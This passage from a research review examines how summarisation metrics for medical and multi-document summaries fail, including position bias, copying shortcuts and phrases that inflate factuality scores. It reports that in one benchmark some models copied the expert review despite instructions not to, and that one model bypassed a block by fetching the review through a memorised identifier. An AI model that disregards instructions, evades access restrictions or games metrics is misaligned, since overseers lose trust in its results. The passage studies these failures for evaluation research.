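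Some of the variation that DeYoung and colleagues measured may come from BERT, which could rate two wordings of the same opinion differently. People could check this by reading a sample of the summaries. If a model chooses its words partly at random, an evaluator should also run it several times with the inputs in the same order, to see how much its conclusions vary without shuffling.

### Choosing among several candidates

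A system that states the wrong conclusion may have come close to writing the right one. DeYoung and colleagues tried to exploit this by generating five candidate summaries for each case and selecting the one whose conclusion best fits the sources. The method has three steps:

1. **Estimate the target.** A separate sentiment model labels each review as positive or negative, and the share of positive labels becomes the target, $\hat{z}$.
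2. **Write varied candidates.** The system produces five summaries, with a penalty for making them similar to one another.
3. **Select the closest.** From the set of candidates $C$, the software picks

$$y^* = \arg\min_{c \in C} \, |g(c) - \hat{z}|$$

For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 37% positive. The five candidates had sentiment scores of 24%, 29%, 41%, 43% and 43%, so the software chose the one at 41%.

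PRIMERA's R² rose from 0.608 to 0.749, while its ROUGE-1 fell from 0.254 to 0.240. A developer who chose between the two versions by ROUGE would have rejected the improvement. Selecting from PRIMERA's five most probable summaries, without the penalty for similarity, raised R² to 0.685 and left ROUGE-1 unchanged. Selection alone therefore produced about half of the gain, and the more varied candidates produced the rest, along with the loss of ROUGE. GPT-4's R² barely rose, from 0.808 to 0.814.

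These gains are probably overstated, because the same BERT model selected the summaries and measured the result. If it overrates a candidate's sentiment, that error can lead to the candidate being selected and then counted as a success. A blind comparison provides stronger evidence. Two of the researchers read 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries without knowing which method had produced each summary, and they preferred the selected ones significantly more often. However, they drew the pairs from the fifth of cases where the two summaries differed most in sentiment, so the benefit on a typical film is likely to be smaller.

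For medicine, the target was RobotReviewer's majority verdict on the individual trials. If no candidate summary agreed with that verdict, the system produced no summary. PRIMERA's macro-F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.617 on the reviews it summarised, but 28% of reviews got no summary. With GPT-4, 45% got none.

Withholding a misleading medical summary can be sensible, but a majority vote is a crude target. Several trials may each be too small to show a significant effect, yet show one when pooled in a meta-analysis. The vote would then steer the system away from the correct conclusion.

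### Newer models and conflicting sources

The order of the input articles still affects summaries by recent models. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. The overviews were more similar, as measured by BERTScore, to whichever article came first. The differences were between 0.02 and 0.04, and position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores.

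ROUGE-L and SummaC showed no significant effect of position. But Ma's test did not account for the same articles appearing in every order. Comparing each article with itself in different positions would remove the differences between articles, and might have revealed an effect on ROUGE-L, which was close to significant for the articles in favour. BERTScore measures only similarity of content, and a summary can resemble the first article more closely without taking its side.

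Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, reversed the procedure by keeping the summary fixed and removing sources afterwards. A small language model calculates how probable the summary's words are when it reads different combinations of the sources. A source that makes the summary much more probable has contributed a lot. With two sources, and $v$ for the average log-probability of a word in the summary, the contribution of the first is

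$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,v(1) - v(\text{none})\,\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,v(1,2) - v(2)\,\big]$$

The researchers convert the contributions into shares and score how unequal the shares are, from 0 when they are equal to 100 when one source accounts for everything. Two sources with shares of 69% and 31% would score 38.

All seven models tested relied more on earlier sources. When the sources took different sides on an issue, the imbalance scores were 29.8 for GPT-5, 31.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 33.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A factuality metric would not reveal this imbalance. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an imbalance score of 34.5, even though the sources supported 92.5% of the claims in its summaries of such disagreements.

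The size of the imbalance is uncertain. When people rated how much each source contributed in a small sample, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 12.9 on opposing viewpoints, less than half the automatic figure. Part of the gap comes from the rating scale, which ran from 1 to 5, so it could not record a contribution of zero. The small language model may also be biased towards earlier sources. Yang and colleagues found that the first source still dominated after they shuffled the order for two of the models. This is evidence of position bias only if "first" refers to the new order, and they do not say whether it does.

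Position matters much less when a model only has to find a fact. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. With 500 questions per language, chance could account for much of a gap of two or three points. But each question had one correct document and 19 distractors, and a model that can find a fact anywhere in its input can still give too much weight to the first of several conflicting trials.

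Weighing medical evidence was still difficult for the models of early 2025. On the questions that Polzak and colleagues took from Cochrane reviews, the best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, chose the reviewers' answer 62.4% of the time. The models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect is uncertain, tending to choose a more definite answer. The systems that wrote "insufficient evidence" in more than half of their summaries made the opposite error, so an evaluator has to check for both. Prompting the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

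Summaries can also underrepresent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 people's opinions on a public question and asked for a summary. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. Some difference is reasonable, because a short summary should give more space to common views. It becomes a fault when the summary suggests a consensus that does not exist.

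Developers can control how a system combines opinions by having it combine them before it writes any text. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, using Rotten Tomatoes data in which about 40% of films had critics who directly disagreed about at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. A language model extracted each critic's verdict on each aspect. An algorithm then found the overall description that disagreed least with the critics as a group, and a second model wrote the summary from it. Strong models such as GPT-5 could also combine the reviews reasonably well while writing, but smaller ones did much worse without the separate step.

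Combining the verdicts before writing the summary lets an evaluator see the rule for combining them and check whether it is a good one. If the algorithm picks the description that conflicts with the fewest verdicts, it will side with the majority on every aspect. When six critics praise the plot and four criticise it, "good plot" conflicts with four verdicts and "bad plot" with six, so the description would call the plot good and the four critics would have no influence on it. Deleting the favourable reviews one at a time would show whether the summary becomes more critical gradually or only when the majority changes.

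## Comparing scores with human judgement in medical reviews

Software sometimes misreads a summary's conclusion, so people have to read some of the summaries too. An evaluator asks readers whether each summary in a sample gets the important points right, then checks whether the metric scores the correct summaries higher than the incorrect ones. If it doesn't, a higher average score on that metric isn't evidence of better summaries.

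### Judging a sample

Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022), in *The patient is more dead than alive*, ran this check on the two systems that DeYoung and colleagues had trained on MS^2. One was BART and the other was LED, a model designed for long inputs. Both received a review's background text and the abstracts of up to 25 studies. The researchers took 100 summaries from each system and compared them with the references on three points:

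- **PICO elements:** does the summary name the same patients, intervention and outcome? (They left out the comparison.)
- **Effect direction:** does it report the same positive effect, negative effect or lack of effect?
- **Strength of claim:** is the claim equally strong, moderate or weak, or does the summary say that there is too little evidence, or make no claim at all?

Direction here means benefit or harm, so "an improvement in mortality" and "reducing mortality" have the same direction. Software that looks for increases and decreases could treat them as opposites.

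Each answer was yes or no, and a summary counted as factually correct only if it passed on all three points. The rules were strict enough that a summary about painkillers in general failed if the review was about acetaminophen. The researchers argue that small errors are more dangerous than large ones, because a doctor will spot an irrelevant answer but may miss one that is slightly wrong. They were lenient only when a reference made several statements and the summary made one, as in 53% of cases. They then compared the summary with the closest statement.

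| Judged correct on | BART | LED |
|---|---|---|
| PICO elements | 45% | 40% |
| Effect direction | 77% | 75% |
| Strength of claim | 45% | 44% |
| All three | 9% | 8% |

The direction figures cover only cases where both texts reported a finding. With 100 summaries per system, the true rate of factually correct summaries could be from about 4% to 16%.

One researcher made all these judgements. Five other people, including a medical professional, rejudged 40 of the summaries and agreed with the overall verdict 94% of the time. Agreement among all six annotators was also high on Fleiss' kappa, at 0.86, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for chance, which matters when most summaries are wrong because people can then agree often just by rejecting everything.

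### Restating the question

Copying the background text scores almost as well on MS^2 as a trained system does, but the similar scores don't show what the system was doing. Reading the summaries showed that 91% of BART's and 85% of LED's largely repeated the content of the background text, usually by paraphrasing the sentence that stated the review's objective.

Only about a third of the summaries contained any detail from the studies, and that detail was useful in four of BART's summaries and two of LED's. More often it caused a mistake. One summary named "robocat", a robot from a single study, although the review's conclusion was about companion robots in general. Another review asked which dry eye symptoms patients find most uncomfortable, but the summary mentioned artificial tears, a treatment that came up in many of the studies.

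The study's main example is a review of scaffolds, implants that replace part of a damaged meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. The reviewers set out to examine "clinical outcomes following partial meniscal replacement using different scaffolds". They concluded that the implants achieved "significant and encouraging improved clinical results". BART's summary described the review as "the first systematic review" of how patients fared after "meniscectomy using different scaffolds", and LED's was nearly identical.

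Neither output reports a finding. BART's adds only two things to the objective. One is the claim to be the first such review, which the objective does not make. The other is the word "meniscectomy", which means removing meniscus tissue, not replacing it. Counting the shared words in the full sentences gives these scores:

| Texts compared | Matching words | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART's summary and the objective | 10 | 0.61 |
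| BART's summary and the reference | 4 | 0.19 |
| The objective and the reference | 5 | 0.26 |

Copying the objective word for word would have beaten BART's paraphrase, because the objective contains "partial" and "replacement", which are also in the reference.

The whole test set shows the same pattern. BART's summaries had an average ROUGE-1 of 37.36 against the background text and 27.34 against the references. The gap was relatively larger for pairs of words (23.18 and 9.23), which suggests that BART copied phrases from the background text rather than only sharing its vocabulary.

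Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that LED may have relied too much on the background text because that text received *global attention*. To save computation, LED links most words only to their neighbours, but developers can give chosen words global attention, which links them to the entire input. DeYoung and colleagues gave it to the background text. Otmakhova and colleagues did not test their explanation by removing the global attention. The explanation also fits LED better than BART, which has no such mechanism but restated the background text slightly more often. For BART, the software attached the background text to each study separately, and this repetition may have had a similar effect.

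### A default answer

Effect direction looks like the one thing these systems did well. However, both had a default: they reported a positive effect almost every time they reported anything. The study's percentages correspond to these counts:

| | BART | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where both texts report a direction | 62 | 55 |
| System reported a positive effect | 56 | 52 |
| System was right | 49 | 39 |
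| Always answering "positive" would be right | 47 | 40 |
| System recognised a finding of no effect | 3 of 12 | 0 of 14 |

(The counts imply accuracies of 79% and 71%, slightly different from the 77% and 75% that the study reports elsewhere.)

A rule that always answers "positive" would have given two fewer correct answers than BART and one more than LED. The rule scores well because most of these reviews reported a benefit, so it is wrong mainly when a treatment does not work, which is when a doctor most needs a correct answer.

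This seems to conflict with DeYoung and colleagues' own labels for MS^2, in which "no change" was the most common direction. But their software labelled every pairing of a treatment and an outcome in an abstract, while the human annotators judged one finding per summary and set aside texts that made no claim.

A system can also combine the default with restating the question. About 80% of the review questions in the sample were about whether an intervention affects an outcome, and a system can turn such a question into a positive statement without using any of the studies. The statement will name the right patients, intervention and outcome, and will usually have the right direction. BART may have produced some of its factually correct summaries, which were 9% of the total, in this way. An evaluator can check for the default by calculating accuracy separately for references that report a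 benefit, a harm or no effect.

The default depends on the training data. Systems trained on Cochrane reviews tend to fall back on "insufficient evidence", as their repeated phrases showed. Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022), in *M3*, found the same preference with a different test. They rewrote 167 conclusions from reviews of eye diseases, mostly by changing a definite finding to a statement that there was no evidence for it, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two versions. A BART model trained on Cochrane reviews assigned the true conclusion a higher probability in only 9% of the pairs. Wording may explain part of this result, since stock phrases are easy to predict.

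### Whether the score separates right from wrong

Otmakhova and colleagues compared the ROUGE scores of correct and incorrect summaries, for each of the three points and for all three together. None of the differences was statistically significant, for either system or any of the three versions of ROUGE. BERTScore did slightly better on PICO elements but could not detect errors in direction or strength.

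These tests could have missed a modest relationship. With nine correct summaries and 91 incorrect ones, a standard test reliably detects only a gap of about one standard deviation. For PICO elements, where BART's summaries split 45 to 55, the smallest gap it reliably detects is a little over half a standard deviation.

The *M3* study provides more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the input and watched the score and the human judgements move in opposite directions. They gave DeYoung and colleagues' BART system the relevant findings from each study, without the background text. They then added a short prompt listing the PICO elements, and judged 50 summaries from each version:

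| | Findings only | Findings and PICO prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 23.7 | 38.6 |
| ROUGE-2 | 5.8 | 19.2 |
| BERTScore | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| PICO elements correct | 26% | 6% |
| Correct on all three points | 14% | 0% |

The system pasted the prompt into its sentences. Given a prompt that listed ginkgo biloba as the treatment and vision as the outcome, it wrote "Gingko biloba vision improved after treatment with Ginkgo biloba extract". The sentences contained all the expected words, so ROUGE-1 rose by 15 points on average, but they no longer made sense.

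The same study also suggests that copying is not always a fault. The researchers judged 30 summaries from each of nine models, and the best model was PRIMERA without any training on medical reviews. It mostly joined whole sentences from the studies, with a ROUGE-1 of 74.5 against its inputs and 20.2 against the references. Eleven of its 30 summaries were correct on all three points. A BART model trained on Cochrane reviews had the highest ROUGE-1 against the references, 24.6, but got only three summaries right. PRIMERA had an advantage because people had already selected the relevant sentences for it. Copying those sentences worked when the studies agreed, but failed when the conclusion required combining the studies' findings.

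ROUGE can also reward content that a system could not have found in its input. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) found that most facts in the reference summaries, which doctors wrote when patients left hospital, had no identifiable support in the model's input. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with how well the output matched these unsupported facts, and only 0.10 with how well it matched the supported ones.

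### Ranking six systems

People mostly use metrics to choose between systems, so an evaluator also needs to know whether a metric ranks systems as human judges would. Wang and colleagues tested this with six systems from the 2022 competition on Cochrane reviews. Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training answered eight questions about each of 597 summaries. One question was about fluency, and three asked whether the population, intervention and outcome matched the reference. The other four recorded the effect direction and the strength of the claim, once for the summary and once for the reference.

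Separately, five raters compared pairs of summaries and chose the one that more accurately reflected the reference, or neither. The researchers combined their 452 comparisons into a single ranking.

The researchers also calculated *Input Match*, the share of a system's summaries that were closer in wording to one of the trials than to the reference. A high value may mean that the system picks a trial and copies it. In this table, the columns between the system's name and Input Match are ranks, with 1 the best:

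| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Judges: PIO elements | Judges: direction | Judges: preference | Input Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.15 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.31 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.36 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.38 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.48 |

SciSpace came first on BERTScore and on three other metrics that compare the meaning of whole texts, and second on ROUGE. It also had the highest Input Match, but the raters liked it least. They liked ITTC-1 best, though it came fifth on ROUGE. SciSpace may have copied single trials and scored well on the metrics as a result, but these results don't prove it.

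The evidence that high ROUGE scores go with poor summaries is weak. ITTC-2 came first on ROUGE and second with the raters. Across all six systems, the rank correlation between ROUGE and preference is 0.03, which is no sign of a relationship, but with so few systems only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would be statistically significant. The rankings are also unstable. On the competition's full test set, where the scores were averaged differently, SciSpace was last of the six on BERTScore.

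Input Match closely tracks the raters' preferences. The less a system's summaries resembled a trial, the higher the system ranked, with only ITTC-1 and ITTC-2 out of order. But Input Match falls when a summary resembles the reference, and the raters compared summaries with that same reference, so the two measures would tend to agree even if no system copied. Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern of copying. The systems reported the same direction as the most similar trial 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 48% for the human-written references.

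The scores of individual summaries are better evidence because there are hundreds of them. The correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' judgements was −0.010 for PIO elements, 0.007 for direction and −0.035 for strength of claim. With a sample this large, a true correlation much above 0.1 is unlikely.

Some of the human judgements were unreliable, which could hide a real relationship with the automatic scores. When both annotators judged the same summaries, they agreed only 36% of the time on the outcome, 56% on the population and 54% on the strength of the reference's claim. But they agreed 90% of the time on the direction in each text, so annotator disagreement can't explain why ROUGE failed to track direction.

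Preference rankings can also be a poor guide to whether summaries match the reference's direction. ITTC-2 came second in the preference ranking although it was the worst at this. Raters were told to judge accuracy, but their combined choices tracked fluency and PIO elements and had no clear relation to direction. Evaluators who care about the finding should therefore ask about it separately.

### Two metrics designed for medicine

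Wang and colleagues proposed a metric called PIO-Overlap. A language model marks the phrases that name the population, intervention and outcome in the summary and in the reference. Two phrases match if they have the same label and one contains the other. If $P_R$ is the set of marked phrases in the reference and $P_S$ the set in the summary, then

$$\text{PIO-Overlap} = \frac{|P_S \cap P_R|}{|P_R|}$$

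This was the only metric with a clear relation to the annotators' answers. Its correlation with their judgement of PIO elements was 0.358, and it ranked ITTC-1 first and SciSpace last, as the annotators did. Its correlation with direction was only 0.033, as expected, because it ignores the finding. In the migraine example, the restated question and the opposite finding would both get full marks, because both name the drug, the pain and the adults with migraine. On MS^2, a system could get full marks by copying the background text. The matching rule is also loose enough to match "women" with "women with pre-eclampsia", which the stricter annotation of MS^2 summaries would have counted as an error.

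Delta-EI barely covered this gap, although it compares the directions that a classifier detects in the two texts. Lower values mean closer agreement, so its correlation with the annotators' judgement of direction should be strongly negative, but it was −0.060 and not statistically significant. Delta-EI also ranked ITTC-2 first, the system that the annotators placed last on direction. Wang and colleagues still consider the metric promising, because summaries with the right direction were slightly more likely to have low values.

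The developers of ITTC-1 and ITTC-2 had come across a similar problem. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2022), in *LED down the rabbit hole*, trained several versions of PRIMERA on Cochrane reviews. One was an ordinary version, and another gave global attention to the words naming PICO elements:

| | Ordinary version | Attention on PICO elements |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-EI (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.251 |
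| Direction judged correct | 60% | 40% |
| Summaries reporting insufficient evidence | 35% | 90% |

Delta-EI improved while human ratings of direction got worse. The human percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests samples of about 20 summaries, so the fall from 60% to 40% could be chance. The rise in "insufficient evidence" is too large to be chance. Delta-EI may have improved because the classifier labels this phrase as "no change", which matches many of the Cochrane references, since about two-thirds of those reviews find no significant effect. The researchers suspect that words with global attention pick up whatever is common across the training set instead of what a particular group of trials reports.

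### Large language models and medical experts

Large language models do not need training on medical reviews, but they may still have defaults like those that such training creates. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 summarise the trials behind 50 Cochrane reviews, first one by one and then together. Three people with medical training judged every result. They found that the input supported most of the summaries, but more than half of them disagreed with the reviewers' conclusion. Most of GPT-3's summaries reported a benefit, while the reviewers were more cautious.

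Many of these summaries would have scored well on a factuality metric, since the trials supported them. GPT-3 often copied sentences with little or no change, and in over 70% of the summaries at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched the input. Shaib and colleagues suggest that this copying explains how a summary could agree with some of the trials and still contradict the review.

Later studies differ on whether experts prefer summaries by people or by models. Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, asked biomedical experts to compare model summaries with the results and conclusions from Cochrane abstracts. Claude 3's summaries won 81% of their comparisons and GPT-4's 54%, while the Cochrane texts won 20%. The experts mainly valued clear writing, and their preferences did not correlate with how factual or complete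 they considered a summary.

The Cochrane texts also scored lowest on factuality, at 2.30 out of 5 compared with 2.62 to 3.27 for the models. But the experts rated how accurately each summary reflected the claims of ten individual studies. A reviewer who discounts a weak trial, or pools several, will depart from what some of those studies claim. This measure can therefore penalise synthesis.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short answer to a clinical question, then rated answers by other specialists and by three models from early 2025 without knowing who had written which. They preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases, but the average score for correctness was 9.14 out of 10 for the specialists and 9.12 for Sonnet, the best model.

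The scoring method may explain why the numbers were so close. Raters started at 10 and took off a point for each flaw, so a summary that listed accurate findings could score as well as one that interpreted them. In their comments, the specialists praised authors who interpreted the data instead of quoting it. Genre may also explain why the two studies disagree. Lozano and colleagues asked for 200 to 300 words written for practising clinicians, while Cochrane abstracts are dense and technical.

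The largest recent comparison with expert conclusions is a benchmark by Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* Models searched the web for evidence on 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews and wrote a conclusion for each. Software then split the conclusions into single facts, and an LLM judge compared them with the review. If a share $s$ of a model's facts is supported by the review and a share $c$ contradicts it, then

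$$\text{precision} = s\,(1 - c)$$

Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the model's conclusion includes.

The models could take a new shortcut by finding the Cochrane review and copying its answer. Some did so even when told not to. When the researchers blocked access to the reviews, the F1 of OpenAI's o3-deep-research fell from 0.508 to 0.337. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the block by fetching a review through an identifier it had memorised, until the researchers closed that route. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, reached 0.411 with the reviews blocked, compared with 0.95 for submitting the reviewers' own conclusions.

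Jung and colleagues read 20 records of the models' work to check whether low scores meant only that the models had failed to find the right studies. They found errors of synthesis in 18, such as overstating the certainty of very uncertain evidence, and errors in finding or choosing sources in only six. Across the systems in the main test, between 45% and 84% of conclusions contradicted the review at least once, and reversed treatment effects were among the common errors.

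Polzak and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently better at matching Cochrane conclusions, and that fine-tuning on medical knowledge made models worse at this.

### How well LLM judges agree with experts

Doctors in Jung and colleagues' study needed about six minutes per fact. Because expert judgement is so slow, researchers increasingly use LLM judges instead. The scores these judges give need to be checked against human judgement, like those of any other metric.

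Jung and colleagues had two doctors label 129 facts from the models' conclusions as supported, contradicted or neither, and 119 facts from the reviews as included or missing. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, the equivalent of Fleiss' kappa for two raters:

| Agreement (kappa) | Facts in the model's conclusion | Facts in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two doctors | 0.52 | 0.66 |
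| Between the judge and a doctor, on average | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The judge, gpt-5.4-mini, agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. But only 19 of the facts were contradictions, so there is much less evidence about how well it detects a reversed finding. Such an error also lowers the score only slightly. If a conclusion has ten facts, and the review supports nine and contradicts only the main finding, precision is still 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

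Automatic judges do worse on broader questions. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with experts was 0.50 for coverage, 0.35 for factuality and 0.04 for coherence. GPT-4 gave each system the same average score for coverage as for factuality, while the experts rated factuality lower than coverage every time. Either GPT-4 did not distinguish between the two, or the published table contains an error.

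That study also found a better result for ROUGE, whose scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' factuality ratings, while metrics designed to measure factuality correlated only weakly. The researchers calculated ROUGE against the sources rather than a reference summary. The experts also compared summaries with the sources, so a summary that kept close to the sources' wording would tend to do well on both ROUGE and the experts' ratings.

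*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and human experts in many settings, but with large differences between tasks, scoring instructions and models. Narrow questions seem to help. The metrics for medical summaries in *MAPLE* (2026) all correlated strongly with human judgements on 160 examples. The human annotators had the same small decisions to make as the software, and the researchers combined both sets of decisions with the same formulas. This shows that the software can replace the annotators on those decisions, but it would take a separate test to show that the formulas capture what a doctor needs from a summary.

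## Testing whether the metric can be fooled

Comparing a metric's scores with human judgements shows whether the two agree on a particular set of summaries, but not why. Suppose the accurate summaries in a sample are also the ones that copy most from their sources. A metric that measured only copying would match the human judgements, but it would also give a high score to a summary that copied a misleading sentence. To find out what a metric measures, an evaluator can change a summary in a way that makes it no better and check whether the score rises.

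The result is easier to interpret alongside a change that does improve the summary. Let $m$ be the metric, $y$ a summary that contains an error, $y_h$ the same summary after a harmless edit such as rewording, and $y_c$ the same summary with the error corrected. A sound metric should give

$$m(y_h) - m(y) \approx 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad m(y_c) - m(y) > 0$$

The first difference also helps an evaluator judge how large a lead must be to suggest better summaries. If harmless edits typically move the score by 0.1, a lead of 0.05 may reflect only a difference in wording.

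### Meaningless text with a high ROUGE score

In 2007, a few years after ROUGE was released, Jonas Sjöbergh tested it this way. He built summaries one word at a time from word pairs that were frequent in the source. The summaries got high ROUGE scores, although no reader would have considered them good.

The migraine example shows how this is possible. The reference is "the drug reduces pain in adults with migraine". The string "with migraine reduces pain in adults the drug" contains the same eight words, so its ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.0. Five of its seven word pairs also match, giving a ROUGE-2 of 0.714. The correct paraphrase scored 0.125 on ROUGE-1 and 0 on ROUGE-2. The words in this string come from the reference, but Sjöbergh's method did not need the reference, because the word pairs that a source repeats most often, such as "with migraine", are likely to appear there too.

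Researchers have since fooled newer metrics with deliberately bad summaries too.

### Harmless edits and real corrections

Factuality metrics should be harder to fool, because they compare the summary's statements with the source. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six of them. QuestEval relies on questions and answers, and SummaC-Conv is a version of SummaC, the metric that favoured random sentences from Supreme Court briefs. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to score a text against its source. The sixth is GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge.

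The researchers first checked how well surface features alone could predict human verdicts. They trained a small neural network on features such as the share of new words, the overlap in word pairs and names, and the length of the source relative to the summary. For each summary, the network estimated the probability $p$ that people had judged it consistent with the source, and its confidence was $|p - 0.5|$. The researchers labelled the fifth of summaries with the lowest confidence *medium*. They labelled the rest *easy* if the network was right and *hard* if it was wrong. For example, a sentence copied from the source with one number changed would probably be hard, because its surface features resemble those of an accurate summary.

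All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and poorly on the hard ones. QuestEval's and SummaC-Conv's scores dropped sharply, while the trained models and the LLM judge did better on the medium cases. This suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same surface features as the network, but annotation mistakes could also contribute to the drop. If an annotator wrongly marks an accurate, heavily copied sentence as inconsistent, the network's correct prediction counts as an error and the sentence goes into the hard group, where even a perfect metric would appear to fail on it.

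The second experiment avoids this problem by changing the summaries directly. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries in which people had found errors, each paired with a minimally corrected version. They also had a GPT-4 model make harmless edits, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences and replacing words with synonyms. In another edit, the model added the source sentence least relevant to the summary.

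QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors. All of the other five metrics except the LLM judge gave disproportionately high scores to faulty summaries with an irrelevant source sentence added. In many cases, adding this sentence raised the score at least as much as correcting the error.

If a metric averages over sentences, a system could improve its score by padding its summaries with sentences copied from the source. The metric would be working as designed, because a larger share of each summary would be true to the source, but any errors would remain.

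Some harmless edits lowered the scores. MiniCheck and UniEval often penalised sentences that expressed the same meaning with a negation, for example by replacing "mistakenly believed" with "did not realize". The edits affected the LLM judge less, and it was the only metric that consistently separated real corrections from harmless edits. However, the model that made the edits may occasionally have introduced errors.

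### Empty phrases that raise the score

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise the scores with text that has no content. For each metric, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary was consistent with the source, worded slightly differently for each metric. They scored the fragment and the sentence alone and at the end of real summaries.

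On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher on average than the summaries they replaced. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. This increase was often larger than the score gap between large models such as GPT-4 and much smaller ones. On a leaderboard that used one of these metrics, adding a fixed phrase could therefore raise a system's score more than switching to a better model.

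The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the effect:

| Metric | Statement | Statement alone | Phrase alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | Number of people in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Benefits of a text-encoding method | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | Release date of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

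For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is the average of the two separate scores, so in these examples the phrase raises the score through averaging alone. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined score is well above the average, so the phrase must also affect how the metric scores the statement beside it.

One objection is that ordinary summaries don't contain such text and developers never trained the metrics on it, so the metrics' behaviour on it may be a poor guide to how they score normal output. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these metrics as suitable for any document and any summary, which leaves it unclear what would count as normal. They also found "the document discusses" by searching for wording that was common in high-scoring summaries, so similar wording does occur in real output. Real systems also add copied sentences. The objection is stronger for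 the sentence that asserts its own consistency, which a system would be unlikely to write unless its developers were training it to maximise the metric.

The LLM judge barely responded to the phrases, but it had a different weakness. To test whether it relied on the source or on its own knowledge, the researchers used a set of Wikipedia claims, each paired with a false variant and a document rewritten to support that variant. Given the rewritten document, the judge should score the false claim high and the true one low, because the task is to check consistency with the source.

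The judge scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original documents and 3% with the rewritten ones. The average difference between the two claims' scores also shrank significantly with the rewritten documents. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model from 2024, so current judges may have a different error rate. These errors could matter most when a summary reports something unexpected, such as a new trial that contradicts established treatment.

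### Metrics that favour copied text

A preference for copying is the bias that matters most for detecting shortcuts. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found it in two early factuality metrics, FactCC and DAE. Using CNN/Daily Mail summaries by 16 systems, they compared both metrics with human ratings and with density, the measure of copying that gives long fragments more weight. FactCC's correlation with human ratings was 0.36 and DAE's was 0.38, but their correlations with density were 0.59 and 0.76. Density matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC did.

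Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each measure put two systems in the same order as the human raters. They did this for all 16 systems, and separately for those that were faithful (above 4.5 out of 5) without copying very long passages (density below 30):

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy less |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
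| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Over all pairs, the trained metrics appear useful, but simply measuring copying works slightly better. Among the more abstractive systems, where copying no longer separates good from bad, FactCC and DAE did worse than random guessing. That group contains only some of the 16 systems, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

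The last row shows that the bias can be partly corrected. The researchers trained a model to recognise faithful summaries while a second component predicted density from the model's internal representation. They penalised the model whenever this prediction was accurate, which pushed it to rely on other evidence.

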